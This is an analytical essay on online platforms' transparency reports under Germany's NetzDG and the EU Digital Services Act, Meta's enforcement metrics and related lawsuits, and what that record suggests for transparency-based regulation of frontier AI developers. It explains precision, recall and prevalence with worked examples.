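# What platform transparency reports have told regulators, and what follows for frontier AI reporting

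## What a transparency report contains and how a regulator can use it

A transparency report is a periodic publication in which a company describes its own conduct and gives figures on it. Online platforms have published these reports since 2010. Many cover content moderation, including how many posts a platform took down, how many complaints it received, and how fast it dealt with them. German and EU law later made these reports compulsory, but that does not show whether the figures have helped a regulator catch a platform breaking the law.

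Content moderation is finding and dealing with material that breaks the law or a platform's own rules. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) (Council of the European Union, 2022), a platform moderates not only when it deletes a post but also when it shows the post to fewer people, stops its author earning money from it or suspends the account. The UK regulator Ofcom divides moderation into setting policies and enforcing them. Platforms enforce their policies using employees, contractors' staff and software. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions that eight very large platforms logged over four months in 2023 and 2024, and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority automatically.

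Regulators have to work from summaries written by the platforms, because no regulator can recheck every moderation action by hand. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) studied eight platforms that together sent the EU 630 million records of individual moderation actions in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

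Platforms first published transparency reports voluntarily. In April 2010 Google launched a tool that showed how many requests each country's government had made for user data and for removal of content (Google, *Greater transparency around government*, 2010). Later, in 2015, the marketplace Etsy reported on how it enforced its own rules. By the early 2020s about 70 internet and telecommunications companies had reported voluntarily, according to *History of Transparency Reports*, a page by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

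Germany made reporting mandatory with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), the Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017). From 2018, social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and more than 100 complaints a year had to report every six months on how they handled complaints about unlawful content. The DSA later took precedence over NetzDG, which happened for YouTube on 25 August 2023, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*.

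The DSA applies much more broadly. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, all but the smallest online intermediaries in the EU have had to report at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year and published their first reports in October 2023. All intermediaries covered by the rules now use a common template, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026.

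Lawmakers are now using the same kind of reporting as the basis for regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and a March 2026 amendment brought New York's law close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois then passed a similar law and was the first state to add compulsory third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. All three laws rely on published safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports, all written by the developer. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to document their models, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, adds a procedure for the Commission to evaluate a model itself. John Bailey, in the American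 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that develops too fast for prescriptive rules. That may be so, but transparency is a useful starting point only if regulators can build on it, and more than a decade of platform reporting offers evidence on whether they can.

### What the reports contain

The two compulsory regimes cover similar topics in different detail. The table compares the German law as first passed with the DSA template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024).

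| Subject | NetzDG, 2017 text | DSA template, in use from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about content | Number, by reason and by type of complainant | Number, by category of illegal content |
| Removals | Complaints that led to deletion or blocking | All restrictions, including those the platform imposed unprompted |
| Speed | Bands: within 24 hours, 48 hours, a week, or later | Median time in hours |
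| Appeals | No figure | Number, and how many decisions the platform upheld or reversed |
| Staff | Description of staffing, training and language skills | Number of moderators, internal and external, and by language |
| Users | No figure | Monthly users, for very large platforms by EU country |
| Accuracy | No figure | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems |

The meaning of some of these numbers depends on small counting rules. Under the DSA template, a notice listing ten posts counts as one notice and ten items. A moderator who speaks German and French is counted in both languages' rows, so the rows add up to more than the total number of moderators. The median time to act on a notice may exclude every notice on which the platform took no action. A platform could therefore act quickly on easy cases, take weeks to reject other notices, and still publish a short median.

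User numbers differ somewhat from the other disclosures because they have a direct legal effect. Every online platform above the small-business threshold has to publish them, and the Commission uses them to decide which services count as very large and so carry the heavier duties. They don't show whether a service has broken the rules.

### Counts of activity and measures of quality

Most of these figures are operational metrics, Max Davy's term in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* (January 2026) for counts of what a system did, such as removals, complaints or appeals. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and former data scientist on a platform's trust and safety team, contrasts them with evaluation metrics, which measure how well the system did it. Evaluation metrics require a human judgement about which decisions were right, which log files don't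 contain.

Davy's example is Meta's removal of nudity and sexual content. In late 2024, Meta's count of enforcement actions in this category roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of the material, Meta may have got better at finding it, or its systems may have begun removing posts that broke no rules. The number of appeals stayed level, which seems to be evidence against the last explanation. But the number of *successful* appeals more than doubled, which is evidence for it, unless Meta's reviewers had become readier to admit mistakes. Nobody can calculate the share of removals that were wrong from the number of successful appeals, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal, and some groups appeal far more than others. Meta could have answered the question by checking a random sample of its removals and publishing the result.

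The reports consist mostly of counts, partly because counts take little work to produce. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a practitioners' guide, notes that volume figures need no reviews beyond those done in ordinary enforcement and are usually among the first metrics a moderation team sets up. The DSA's list of required figures largely follows what companies were already publishing.

Three evaluation metrics matter most:

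*Precision* = rule-breaking items removed ÷ all items removed

*Recall* = rule-breaking items removed ÷ all rule-breaking items

*Prevalence* = rule-breaking items ÷ all items

Low precision means much of what a platform takes down is legitimate speech, and low recall means it leaves up much of what it is supposed to catch. Companies often calculate prevalence over views instead of items, so a post with a million views counts more than one nobody saw.

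Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts in six months, of which 1,000 break the rules. It removes 800 posts, 600 of them correctly. In the next six months, it again carries 100,000 posts but removes 1,600. The increase could have many explanations, including these two.

| | First half-year | Next half-year, if users break the rules more | Next half-year, if the filter becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
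| Posts removed | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct removals | 600 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| Prevalence before removals | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

A report that gives only the count shows 1,600 in both cases. Yet users see four times as many rule-breaking posts in one case, while the platform wrongly acts against twice as many authors in the other. The stricter filter also illustrates a choice every platform makes, openly or not. Moderation software typically gives each post a score and acts on those above some threshold, so a platform that lowers the threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also acts on more posts that break no rules.

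The accuracy figures in the bottom row of the table can mislead. Accuracy in the literal sense is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. Because nearly all posts are harmless, a platform that removed nothing would have scored 99% in the first half-year. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, demonstrated the effect on 1.7 million news-site comments, about 100,000 of which human annotators had judged toxic. They built a crude filter from ten keywords. It missed two thirds of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic, but its accuracy was nearly 95%.

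The only evaluation the DSA requires is of automated moderation, for which platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy." Davy judged the indicators that platforms had published to be essentially meaningless. That judgment is partly out of date, because the new template, used for the February 2026 reports, has separate rows for precision and recall. Facebook's overall figures, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues, were 1.0000 for accuracy, 0.96 for precision and 0.52 for recall. The system looks perfect on accuracy alone, but the recall figure implies that it missed nearly half of what it should have caught. The template still has no row for prevalence, and its quality measures cover only automated systems, so it doesn't capture human moderators' error rates.

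Precision is fairly easy to measure because people can check a random sample of what the platform removed. Recall is harder because people have to look for violations among the posts that are still up, where violations are rare. If one remaining post in 1,000 breaks the rules, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires people to label about 96,000 randomly chosen posts. Wei and colleagues found in a simulation that grouping posts by a classifier's score and sampling from each group could save up to half of the labelling. The cost of labelling is therefore a real objection to publishing recall, but a weak one for a company with billions of posts and a large review staff.

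The standard for judging decisions is a harder problem. Davy counts a decision as correct if it follows the platform's own rules. This suits a company checking whether its systems follow its policies, but a regulator often cares about the law instead. A platform could score well on both precision and recall against a lax policy while leaving illegal posts up, and it could quickly change either score by rewriting the policy.

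### Four ways a figure can enter enforcement

The DSA obliges platforms to decide on notices of illegal content in a timely and diligent manner. Imagine a platform that reports a median of 200 hours to act on such notices. A regulator could put that number to use in any of these ways:

- The figure prompts a question. The regulator reads it and sends the platform a request for information, a formal demand for data or documents that carries fines for false or incomplete answers.
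- The regulator cites the figure when it opens a case, as one of its reasons for suspecting a breach.
- The figure serves as proof of a breach. The regulator finds that the platform acted too slowly, and the 200 hours are part of the evidence for that finding.
- The faulty report is itself the breach. The true median was 400 hours, and the regulator penalises the platform for the wrong number, whatever it thinks of the delay.

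A regulator needs much stronger evidence to prove a breach than to ask a question. Almost any odd figure can justify a question, and Meta's 66.6 million removals would have been a good reason to write to the company. The same figure is worthless as proof, because it is consistent with both good and bad moderation. Evaluation metrics come closer to proof, but the regulator also needs a legal standard to judge them against. The DSA sets no minimum for recall, so Facebook's poor score of 0.52 doesn't break a rule by itself. The company under suspicion also calculates the number, and it has little reason to choose a method that would show it broke the rules.

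Punishing a faulty report avoids most of this. Under NetzDG, a network could be fined up to €5 million if it failed, even through negligence, to report correctly, completely and on time. To fine a network for leaving up particular posts, the German authority first had to get a court to rule that the posts were unlawful. It needed no such ruling to fine a network for misreporting, only evidence that the report was wrong or incomplete. But a regulator that punishes misreporting must learn the true number from somewhere other than the report.

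The public record is better for some of these uses than for others. Regulators usually publish reasons when they open or decide a case, and if those reasons never mention a transparency report, that is fair evidence that the report had little influence. But regulators rarely explain what prompted their questions, and an official who reads a report, finds nothing alarming and moves on to another platform leaves no public record. Any count of how often a figure prompted a question is therefore likely to be too low.

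## Voluntary reports: Meta's enforcement figures and what its internal data showed

The earliest voluntary reports dealt mainly with what governments asked companies to do. Google followed its April 2010 tool with its first transparency report that September, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Twitter published one in 2012. *How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) describes how more companies began publishing reports after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance drew attention to their dealings with governments. Companies had little to lose by publishing these figures, because they mostly exposed governments' behaviour.

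In May 2018, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began publishing its Community Standards Enforcement Report, a regular set of figures on how the company enforces its own rules. According to New America's *Digging into Facebook's Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the report had five metrics by its fourth edition: prevalence, content actioned (the number of items Facebook removed or otherwise restricted), proactive rate, appealed content and restored content. That edition was the first to cover Instagram, but it left out the two appeals metrics for Instagram, which had only launched appeals in the second quarter of 2019. Facebook reported prevalence voluntarily, and later EU law did not require it.

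Urman and Makhortykh compared 13 reports from ten companies with the Santa Clara Principles, a list of disclosures that academics and human rights groups drew up in 2018 and revised in 2021. For each item on the list, they noted whether a report gave the data fully, partly or not at all. Companies reported governments' demands much more fully than their own decisions. Nearly every report gave the number of government requests by country, but only Snapchat gave its own removals and suspensions with the full breakdown the principles ask for, and no company fully reported its appeals. Meta gave appeal numbers for only some rules, and none by country. But it was the only company to report, even partly, how many posts it had restored after noticing a mistake itself.

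Urman and Makhortykh checked whether a figure was present, not whether it was correct, and none of their seven items on companies' own decisions covers prevalence, precision or recall. A company could have met all seven and still left readers unable to tell how much rule-breaking material stayed up. ADL's *Platform Transparency Reports*, a review of what the largest platforms publish about hateful content, found no way to verify the reports independently.

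### The proactive rate

Facebook has often cited its proactive rate as evidence that its moderation works:

*Proactive rate* = items removed before any user complained ÷ all items removed

The rate's numerator and denominator both count only items Meta acted on, so the rate can't measure how much Meta missed.

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break the rules. The platform removes 4,000 of them, 3,880 because its software found them and 120 because someone complained. Its proactive rate is 97% and its recall is 4%. The table also shows two changes that make the platform worse. In the first, the platform hides the complaint button, so complaints lead to only 40 removals. In the second, its software also removes 4,000 posts that broke no rules.

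| | Starting point | Complaint button hidden | Software also removes 4,000 harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed before a complaint | 3,880 | 3,880 | 7,880 |
| Removed after a complaint | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Recall | 4% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The proactive rate rises both when a platform ignores user reports and when it deletes legitimate speech, so a regulator who treated a rising rate as good news would reward the platform in either case.

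Facebook's rate for hate speech was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017, which means that most of the hate speech the company removed had first been reported by users. By 2021 the rate was above 97%. The increase presumably benefited people who would otherwise have had to read abuse to report it. But a change in who found the removed posts gives almost no information about the posts that stayed up.

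In October 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken when she left. In March 2021, Facebook employees had estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%. The company was publishing a rate of more than 97% while its staff estimated recall, measured by views, at about 5% or less.

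Facebook replied that the low percentages covered only automated removals and left out other measures, such as ranking hateful posts lower so that fewer people see them. If software accounts for 97% of removals, though, adding the rest would raise a recall of 5% to only about 5.2%, assuming that the two groups of posts drew similar numbers of views. The point about ranking is stronger, because a post that almost nobody sees does less damage than one that goes viral, even if neither is removed.

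Guy Rosen, who ran the company's safety work, also argued that prevalence was the number to watch. He wrote that hate speech made up about 5 of every 10,000 views and that this figure had fallen by almost half in three quarters. This is compatible with the leaked estimate, since prevalence can be low either because a platform catches most hate speech or because hate speech was a small part of what people viewed to begin with. The prevalence figures Facebook published are the better guide to what an average user sees. It did not publish its estimates of recall, the share of hate speech it catches, which would have given a better picture of how well its moderation worked.

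### What appeals can't show

Meta's figures on appeals look like a way to find out how often it removes posts wrongly. Davy's example from late 2024, when actions against nudity doubled to 66.6 million and successful appeals more than doubled, shows the difficulty. If Meta restores only posts that it should have left alone, then:

*Successful appeals* = wrongful removals × share of those that users appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

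Meta publishes the left-hand side. An outsider who wants to know the number of wrongful removals has to guess both of the shares.

The same published figures are consistent with either high or low precision, depending on the guess about what share of wronged users appealed. An invented figure of 600,000 successful appeals against the 66.6 million actions illustrates this. If half of the wronged users appealed and all of them won, Meta would have acted wrongly 1.2 million times, and its precision would have been about 98%. If only one in fifty appealed, and again all of them won, it would have acted wrongly 30 million times, and its precision would have been about 55%.

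Comparing one quarter with the next helps only a little. Removals and successful appeals both roughly doubled, so the number of successful appeals per removal rose only slightly. That would suggest that precision barely changed, provided that wronged users were as likely to appeal as before. But total appeals stayed level, so the share of removals that users appealed fell by about half. Perhaps more of the removals were plainly justified and users didn't bother to appeal, or perhaps more users didn't notice the removal or had given up on appealing. If Meta's software had wrongly removed more posts by users who didn't notice or had given up, precision would have fallen and the appeals data would not have shown it.

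### The expert review of 2019 and the audit of 2022

Facebook had heard this objection years earlier from experts it had chosen. In May 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess the first two editions of its enforcement report and publish recommendations, according to TSPA's *Report Of The Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group*. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University chaired the group. Its members weren't Facebook employees, but the company paid them, which Princeton SPIA (2019) describes as standard for scientific advisory boards in the industry.

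In its 2019 report, the group called on Facebook to publish precision, recall and similar measures for both its software and its human reviewers. The group also asked Facebook to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but warned that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy."

In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook agreed with the group's calls for more transparency and committed to sharing more about enforcement. But Davy calls its detailed response on error measures non-committal. Facebook argued that ambiguous cases would complicate these metrics, although it already used them internally. Trained reviewers will disagree about some posts, but this affects prevalence just as much, because reviewers have to decide whether each sampled post breaks the rules. Facebook published prevalence anyway. It could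 have published error rates together with the rate at which its reviewers disagreed.

More than six years later, Meta still hadn't voluntarily published these measures. It first published standardised precision and recall figures for automated moderation in February 2026, because the DSA template included them. Facebook's reported overall recall of 0.52 is hard to compare with the leaked 3% to 5%, because the leaked estimate covered only hate speech and counted views, while the later figure combined many kinds of violation. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from five years of better software.

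In May 2022, Meta published an outside audit by the accounting firm EY of its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated its metrics fairly and that its internal controls over them worked. The audit is useful because it makes simple fabrication or careless arithmetic less likely. But EY tested the figures against criteria that Meta had set. It didn't assess whether Meta was measuring the right things, and it had no published recall figure to check. An auditor working this way could certify a proactive rate of 97% at a platform that had left up 96,000 of 100,000 rule-breaking posts.

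### The figures in court

US states have gone further than anyone else in the country in using these reports for enforcement. They mostly sued under consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive the public. The states therefore had to show that what Meta told people about its services was misleading, and to do that they needed to find out what Meta knew. They didn't need a legal minimum for recall or a legal maximum for prevalence.

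In October 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court over harm to young users. Their complaint quoted the enforcement report for the third quarter of 2021, in which Meta said that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-injury accounted for less than 0.05% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey from the same quarter, 6.7% of Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content in the past seven days. The states argued that the published figure gave the false impression that such content was very rare.

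Both numbers could be correct. If 0.05% of views contain self-harm content and somebody views 140 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

1 − 0.9995¹⁴⁰ ≈ 7%

For a person who views 1,000 posts, the same calculation gives 39%. The calculation assumes that each view is independent, which is unrealistic because recommendation software shows people more of what they have already looked at. Self-harm posts are therefore probably concentrated in fewer feeds. Prevalence would be the same whether a million teenagers each saw one such post or ten thousand each saw a hundred, but the second case is surely more dangerous. The survey was also imperfect because respondents decided for themselves what counted as self-harm content, and some of what they reported may have been within Meta's rules.

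So the prevalence figure is better criticized for the impression it left than for being miscalculated. No court has decided the issue for the coalition. The federal trial, with 29 states as plaintiffs, was in its second week in August 2026 when Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections for young users. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) reports that a separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion. The multistate deal still needed court approval when the states announced it.

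New Mexico brought its own case against Meta. At a jury trial that ended in March 2026, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety contradicted its internal research, much of which the company had kept secret, MLex reported. Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful material, but conceded that some gets through, according to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to help repair the harm.

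In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found the enforcement reports insufficient to disclose the risks to young users or to correct what Meta had misrepresented, partly because hardly anyone would come across them. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website that held the reports, app users had to go through several menus to reach it, and nobody saw a link when signing up. This matters in a consumer-protection case, where the question is what users knew, but it would matter much less to a regulator, who can be expected to find the reports.

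An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, gave another reason. He testified that the reports assess Meta against its own ability to detect problems, and so don't show teenagers how common harms such as sexual exploitation really are. This criticism is right about the proactive rate but less fair to prevalence, which Meta estimates by having reviewers label a sample of views, including views of posts that its software never flagged. But the reviewers apply Meta's own rules, and many of the harms at issue in the trial didn't consist of rule-breaking posts.

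Meta's internal documents are clearer about those harms. A 2019 document the court cites reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. These figures describe what Meta's recommendation systems did and how teenagers used the app, which even accurate counts of forbidden posts wouldn't have shown.

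A second New Mexico case, filed in 2021 after the data firm Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook users' data, mainly concerned privacy but also covered Facebook's claims about harmful content. In September 2026 a jury found about 43.9 million violations. Reports differ on what the jury decided about content moderation. Schuettler (2026) wrote in *Jury*, an Associated Press report, that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* listed hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of 26 wilfully false statements. The jury considered 34 statements, so it may have found only some of those about content to be false.

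According to Schuettler, Facebook's defence at that trial included the argument that it removes 99% of the content that violates its standards. Taken literally, this is a claim about recall, and the company's own figures for recall are far lower. The number resembles the proactive rates that Facebook publishes for many kinds of content, where 99% means that software found nearly all of the posts that Facebook removed. Either the lawyers or the reporter confused the two measures, which shows how easily one is mistaken for the other.

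In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion, arguing that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The state's attorney general said Meta had signalled an appeal, which could take three or four years. If higher courts accept Meta's argument about reliance, it will be even harder to base a deception case on an enforcement report, because far fewer people read those reports than hear a chief executive's promises.

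### The leaked estimate on scam advertising

Another internal estimate became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Davy treats this as a highly consequential evaluation metric that Meta never meant the public to see. The estimate required someone at Meta to judge which advertisements were illegitimate, and it linked the number of those advertisements to the revenue Meta earned from them.

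Meta objected that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate rough and overly inclusive because it included many legitimate advertisements. That is a reasonable objection to an internal projection, and the true share may well be lower, but Stone declined to give Reuters a corrected figure. Meta instead said that it had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far that year and that user reports of them had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A company could remove that many advertisements and still let most scams through. The fall in user reports is better evidence, although people may report fewer scams because they see fewer of them, because the scams have become more convincing, or because reporting seems pointless.

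In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertising and cited the leaked documents. Meta's enforcement reports had included no estimate of how much the company earned from scams.

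## Germany's NetzDG: the fine for Facebook's complaint count

Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave social networks much less choice than Meta had about which enforcement figures to publish. Germany had first tried voluntary promises, and in 2015 several large networks told a government task force that they would review and delete most reported hate posts within 24 hours. The youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net then tested them by reporting criminal posts as an ordinary user. YouTube removed 90% of the posts, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%, according to the federal government's evaluation of the act (Bundesregierung, 2020).

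The act set deadlines for networks to deal with complaints about 22 existing offences, including incitement to hatred, insult and the use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations. It created no new speech offences. A network had to remove or block a manifestly unlawful post within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. It could take longer than seven days if a post's lawfulness depended on whether a factual claim was true. It had no duty to search for unlawful posts that nobody had complained about.

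The half-yearly report had nine compulsory parts. Besides complaints, removals, speed and staff, it had to cover the network's complaint routes, its criteria for decisions and how it informed both sides of the outcome. The Federal Office of Justice in Bonn enforced the act. It could fine a company up to €50 million, because German law raises the act's basic maximum of €5 million tenfold for companies. To fine a company over its decisions about posts, the office had to show "systemic failure," meaning that poor organisation led the network to mishandle similar complaints repeatedly.

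### Two complaint routes and one count

Networks published vastly different complaint counts in the first two years. The table shows figures the German federal government compiled for the three largest networks, counting each reported post as one complaint.

| | Early 2018 | Late 2018 | Early 2019 | Late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints: Facebook | 1,704 | 1,048 | 1,050 | 4,274 |
| Complaints: Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | 503,464 | 843,527 |
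| Complaints: YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | 304,425 | 277,478 |
| Share leading to removal: Facebook | 21% | 35% | 33% | 24% |
| Share leading to removal: Twitter | 11% | 9% | 9% | 16% |
| Share leading to removal: YouTube | 27% | 22% | 23% | 26% |
| Removals made within 24 hours: Facebook | no figure | 68% | 85% | 87% |
| Removals made within 24 hours: Twitter | 98% | 99% | 66% | 86% |
| Removals made within 24 hours: YouTube | 93% | 95% | 88% | 92% |

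Facebook had the most users of the three and by far the fewest complaints. Even Google+, which closed in April 2019, reported 2,769 complaints for the first half of 2018. Some accounts give Facebook's figure for that period as 886, because Facebook counted each submission as one complaint even if it named several posts.

The gap seems to come mainly from where Facebook put its complaint form. The ordinary report button beside each post led only to a check against Facebook's own rules. To complain under NetzDG, a user had to find a separate link near the site's imprint, the page of company details that German websites carry. Facebook counted only complaints submitted through that form. Twitter and YouTube had built the NetzDG option into their ordinary reporting menus.

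Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, examined all three companies' first reports and complaint forms. Users who reached Facebook's form also saw a warning that false statements could be punishable, which Heldt thought might deter people unsure of the law. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, likewise attributed the more than hundredfold gap in complaint counts to the form's design. Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared Facebook's and Twitter's interfaces and reports, and treated the case as an early example of a regulator acting on "dark patterns," designs that manipulate users.

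These comparisons between services were not experiments, and arguments among strangers on Twitter may well attract more complaints than posts among friends on Facebook. But that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Instagram, which belongs to Facebook and also kept its NetzDG form separate, reported only 252 complaints in the first half of 2019.

The compulsory staffing figures showed the same oddity. According to Heldt, Facebook had about 65 people for NetzDG complaints and Twitter had somewhat more than 50. That is about 14 complaints per person in six months at Facebook and roughly 5,000 at Twitter. A regulator could see from the published figures alone that this difference needed an explanation.

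In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for its first report, the first such fine for a social network according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Basic Thinking (2019) quoted the office's objection that the report listed only a fraction of users' complaints and so gave the public a distorted picture of unlawful content and of how Facebook handled it. The office also found smaller gaps. The report gave incomplete information on the language skills and training of staff, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019), and did not show whether complainants were told the reasons for decisions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

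The office could prove Facebook's transparency report incomplete from the design of its website, which anyone could inspect, without knowing the true number of complaints. It argued that a user who flags a criminal post normally wants it removed, whichever button they press. The flag therefore counts as a NetzDG complaint unless the user could easily see that the chosen route led to no check under the act, and could easily find a convenient route that did. Facebook's pages made neither point clear, so some of the complaints sent through the ordinary button must have belonged in the transparency report, and Facebook had included none of them.

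Facebook argued that the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). It had a point, since the act didn't forbid separate complaint routes, as the office acknowledged, and in June 2020 the Bundestag added a definition of "complaint" to settle the matter. The government maintained that the definition only spelled out what the act had always meant. But the wording hardly explains why Facebook hid the form. If the form was the only complaint procedure that counted, the act required it to be easily recognisable and directly accessible, and a link beside the imprint plainly fell short of that.

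Facebook objected to the fine before the deadline, and the objection would go to the local court in Bonn. The fine was still not final when the German government published its evaluation in September 2020. Facebook's count rose after the fine, from 1,050 complaints in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second, but it was still not reliable. Twitter's count for the second half was almost 200 times as large.

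The office's less visible work on the reports may have achieved more. Its president described that work in a statement to the Bundestag, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* (Friehe, 2020). The office examined every published report and opened proceedings against every network that had published one, first to establish whether the reporting duty applied to it. It found the reports for early 2018 inadequate on nearly every compulsory item. After it raised its objections with the companies, some of them improved their later reports considerably. But the office's questions, as Friehe describes them, were mostly about whether the reports were complete.

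### What the removal and 24-hour rates left open

Critics of NetzDG feared that networks would delete lawful posts to avoid fines, a problem known as overblocking. On average, networks removed about 20% of the posts that users complained about, which the German government took as a sign that they were not simply approving every complaint. That inference is sound, but some of the removed posts could still have been lawful.

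Suppose a network receives complaints about 1,000 posts and removes 200. If 50 of the posts were unlawful, it removed at least 150 lawful ones. If 500 were unlawful, it left at least 300 of them up. The published removal rate is 20% either way. The share of reported posts that are unlawful could plausibly differ that much between networks. When Martin Eifert, a law professor, surveyed networks for the government's evaluation, one replied that 95% of the posts in its NetzDG complaints were manifestly unlawful, and another put the share at 8.69%.

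Most networks first checked a reported post against their own rules and turned to German criminal law only if the post passed, so a removal didn't mean that anyone had judged the post unlawful. Only YouTube reported how many posts it had removed under its own rules, and these were most of its removals. Tworek and Leerssen concluded that NetzDG worked more to enforce community guidelines than to enforce the criminal code.

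The 24-hour rate has a different defect, because it covers only complaints that ended in removal. Wrongly rejecting a complaint about a death threat doesn't change the rate, and a network that removed ten obvious cases within an hour and ignored everything else would score 100%. A low rate didn't prove a breach either. Twitter's fell from 99% to 66% in early 2019, but the 24-hour deadline applied only to manifestly unlawful posts, and the reports didn't separate these from the rest. The third of removals that took longer might all have been difficult cases, for which Twitter had a week. Very fast decisions can also be a bad sign, since the seven-day limit existed to give networks time for careful review. The German government noted that networks often didn't use that time and wanted later evaluations to look into it.

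The evaluation also conceded that the available data could not show the quality of the networks' decisions, so its finding of no indications of overblocking is only weak reassurance. It added that the known court disputes over deleted posts had not arisen from NetzDG complaints. This is better evidence, though few people sue over a deleted post.

The tests by jugendschutz.net before the act came much closer to measuring quality, because the testers knew that the posts they reported were criminal. They measured what share of these posts a network removed after a complaint, which is a form of recall. Tworek and Leerssen compared those results with the later transparency reports and wrote that compliance had risen greatly. But the two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the test posts were all unlawful, while users complained about posts of every kind. The same comparison would wrongly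 suggest that YouTube had become much worse, since it removed 90% of the test posts but only 27% of the posts in its first NetzDG report.

The office could not easily verify what networks wrote. For some compulsory items, such as how a network informed complainants, it could check only that the report contained an answer. A separate dispute suggests that self-reported figures can be very inaccurate. Several networks told Eifert that in many periods they had answered more than half of prosecutors' requests for information about users, but prosecutors put the share at 5% to 10%. The two sides may have counted different things, but anyone who saw only the companies' figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

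The transparency reports couldn't show whether the act reduced hatred, so researchers used other data. Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets by right-wing users in Germany with tweets by similar users in Austria, where the act didn't apply, and found that German tweets about migration became less hateful. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz combined social media data with records of attacks on refugees, and found that attacks fell more in places where more people followed the far right online. Both studies have a comparison group, which the transparency reports lack, but they assume that nothing else changed at the same time for only one group. A fall in hateful tweets also doesn't show how many lawful posts the networks deleted.

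### Cases that began with users and inspections

By the end of June 2020 the office had opened 1,462 proceedings under NetzDG. Users' messages had prompted 1,353 of them, typically because a network had left up a post after a complaint. Only 34 concerned transparency reports, but they led to the single fine imposed up to that point.

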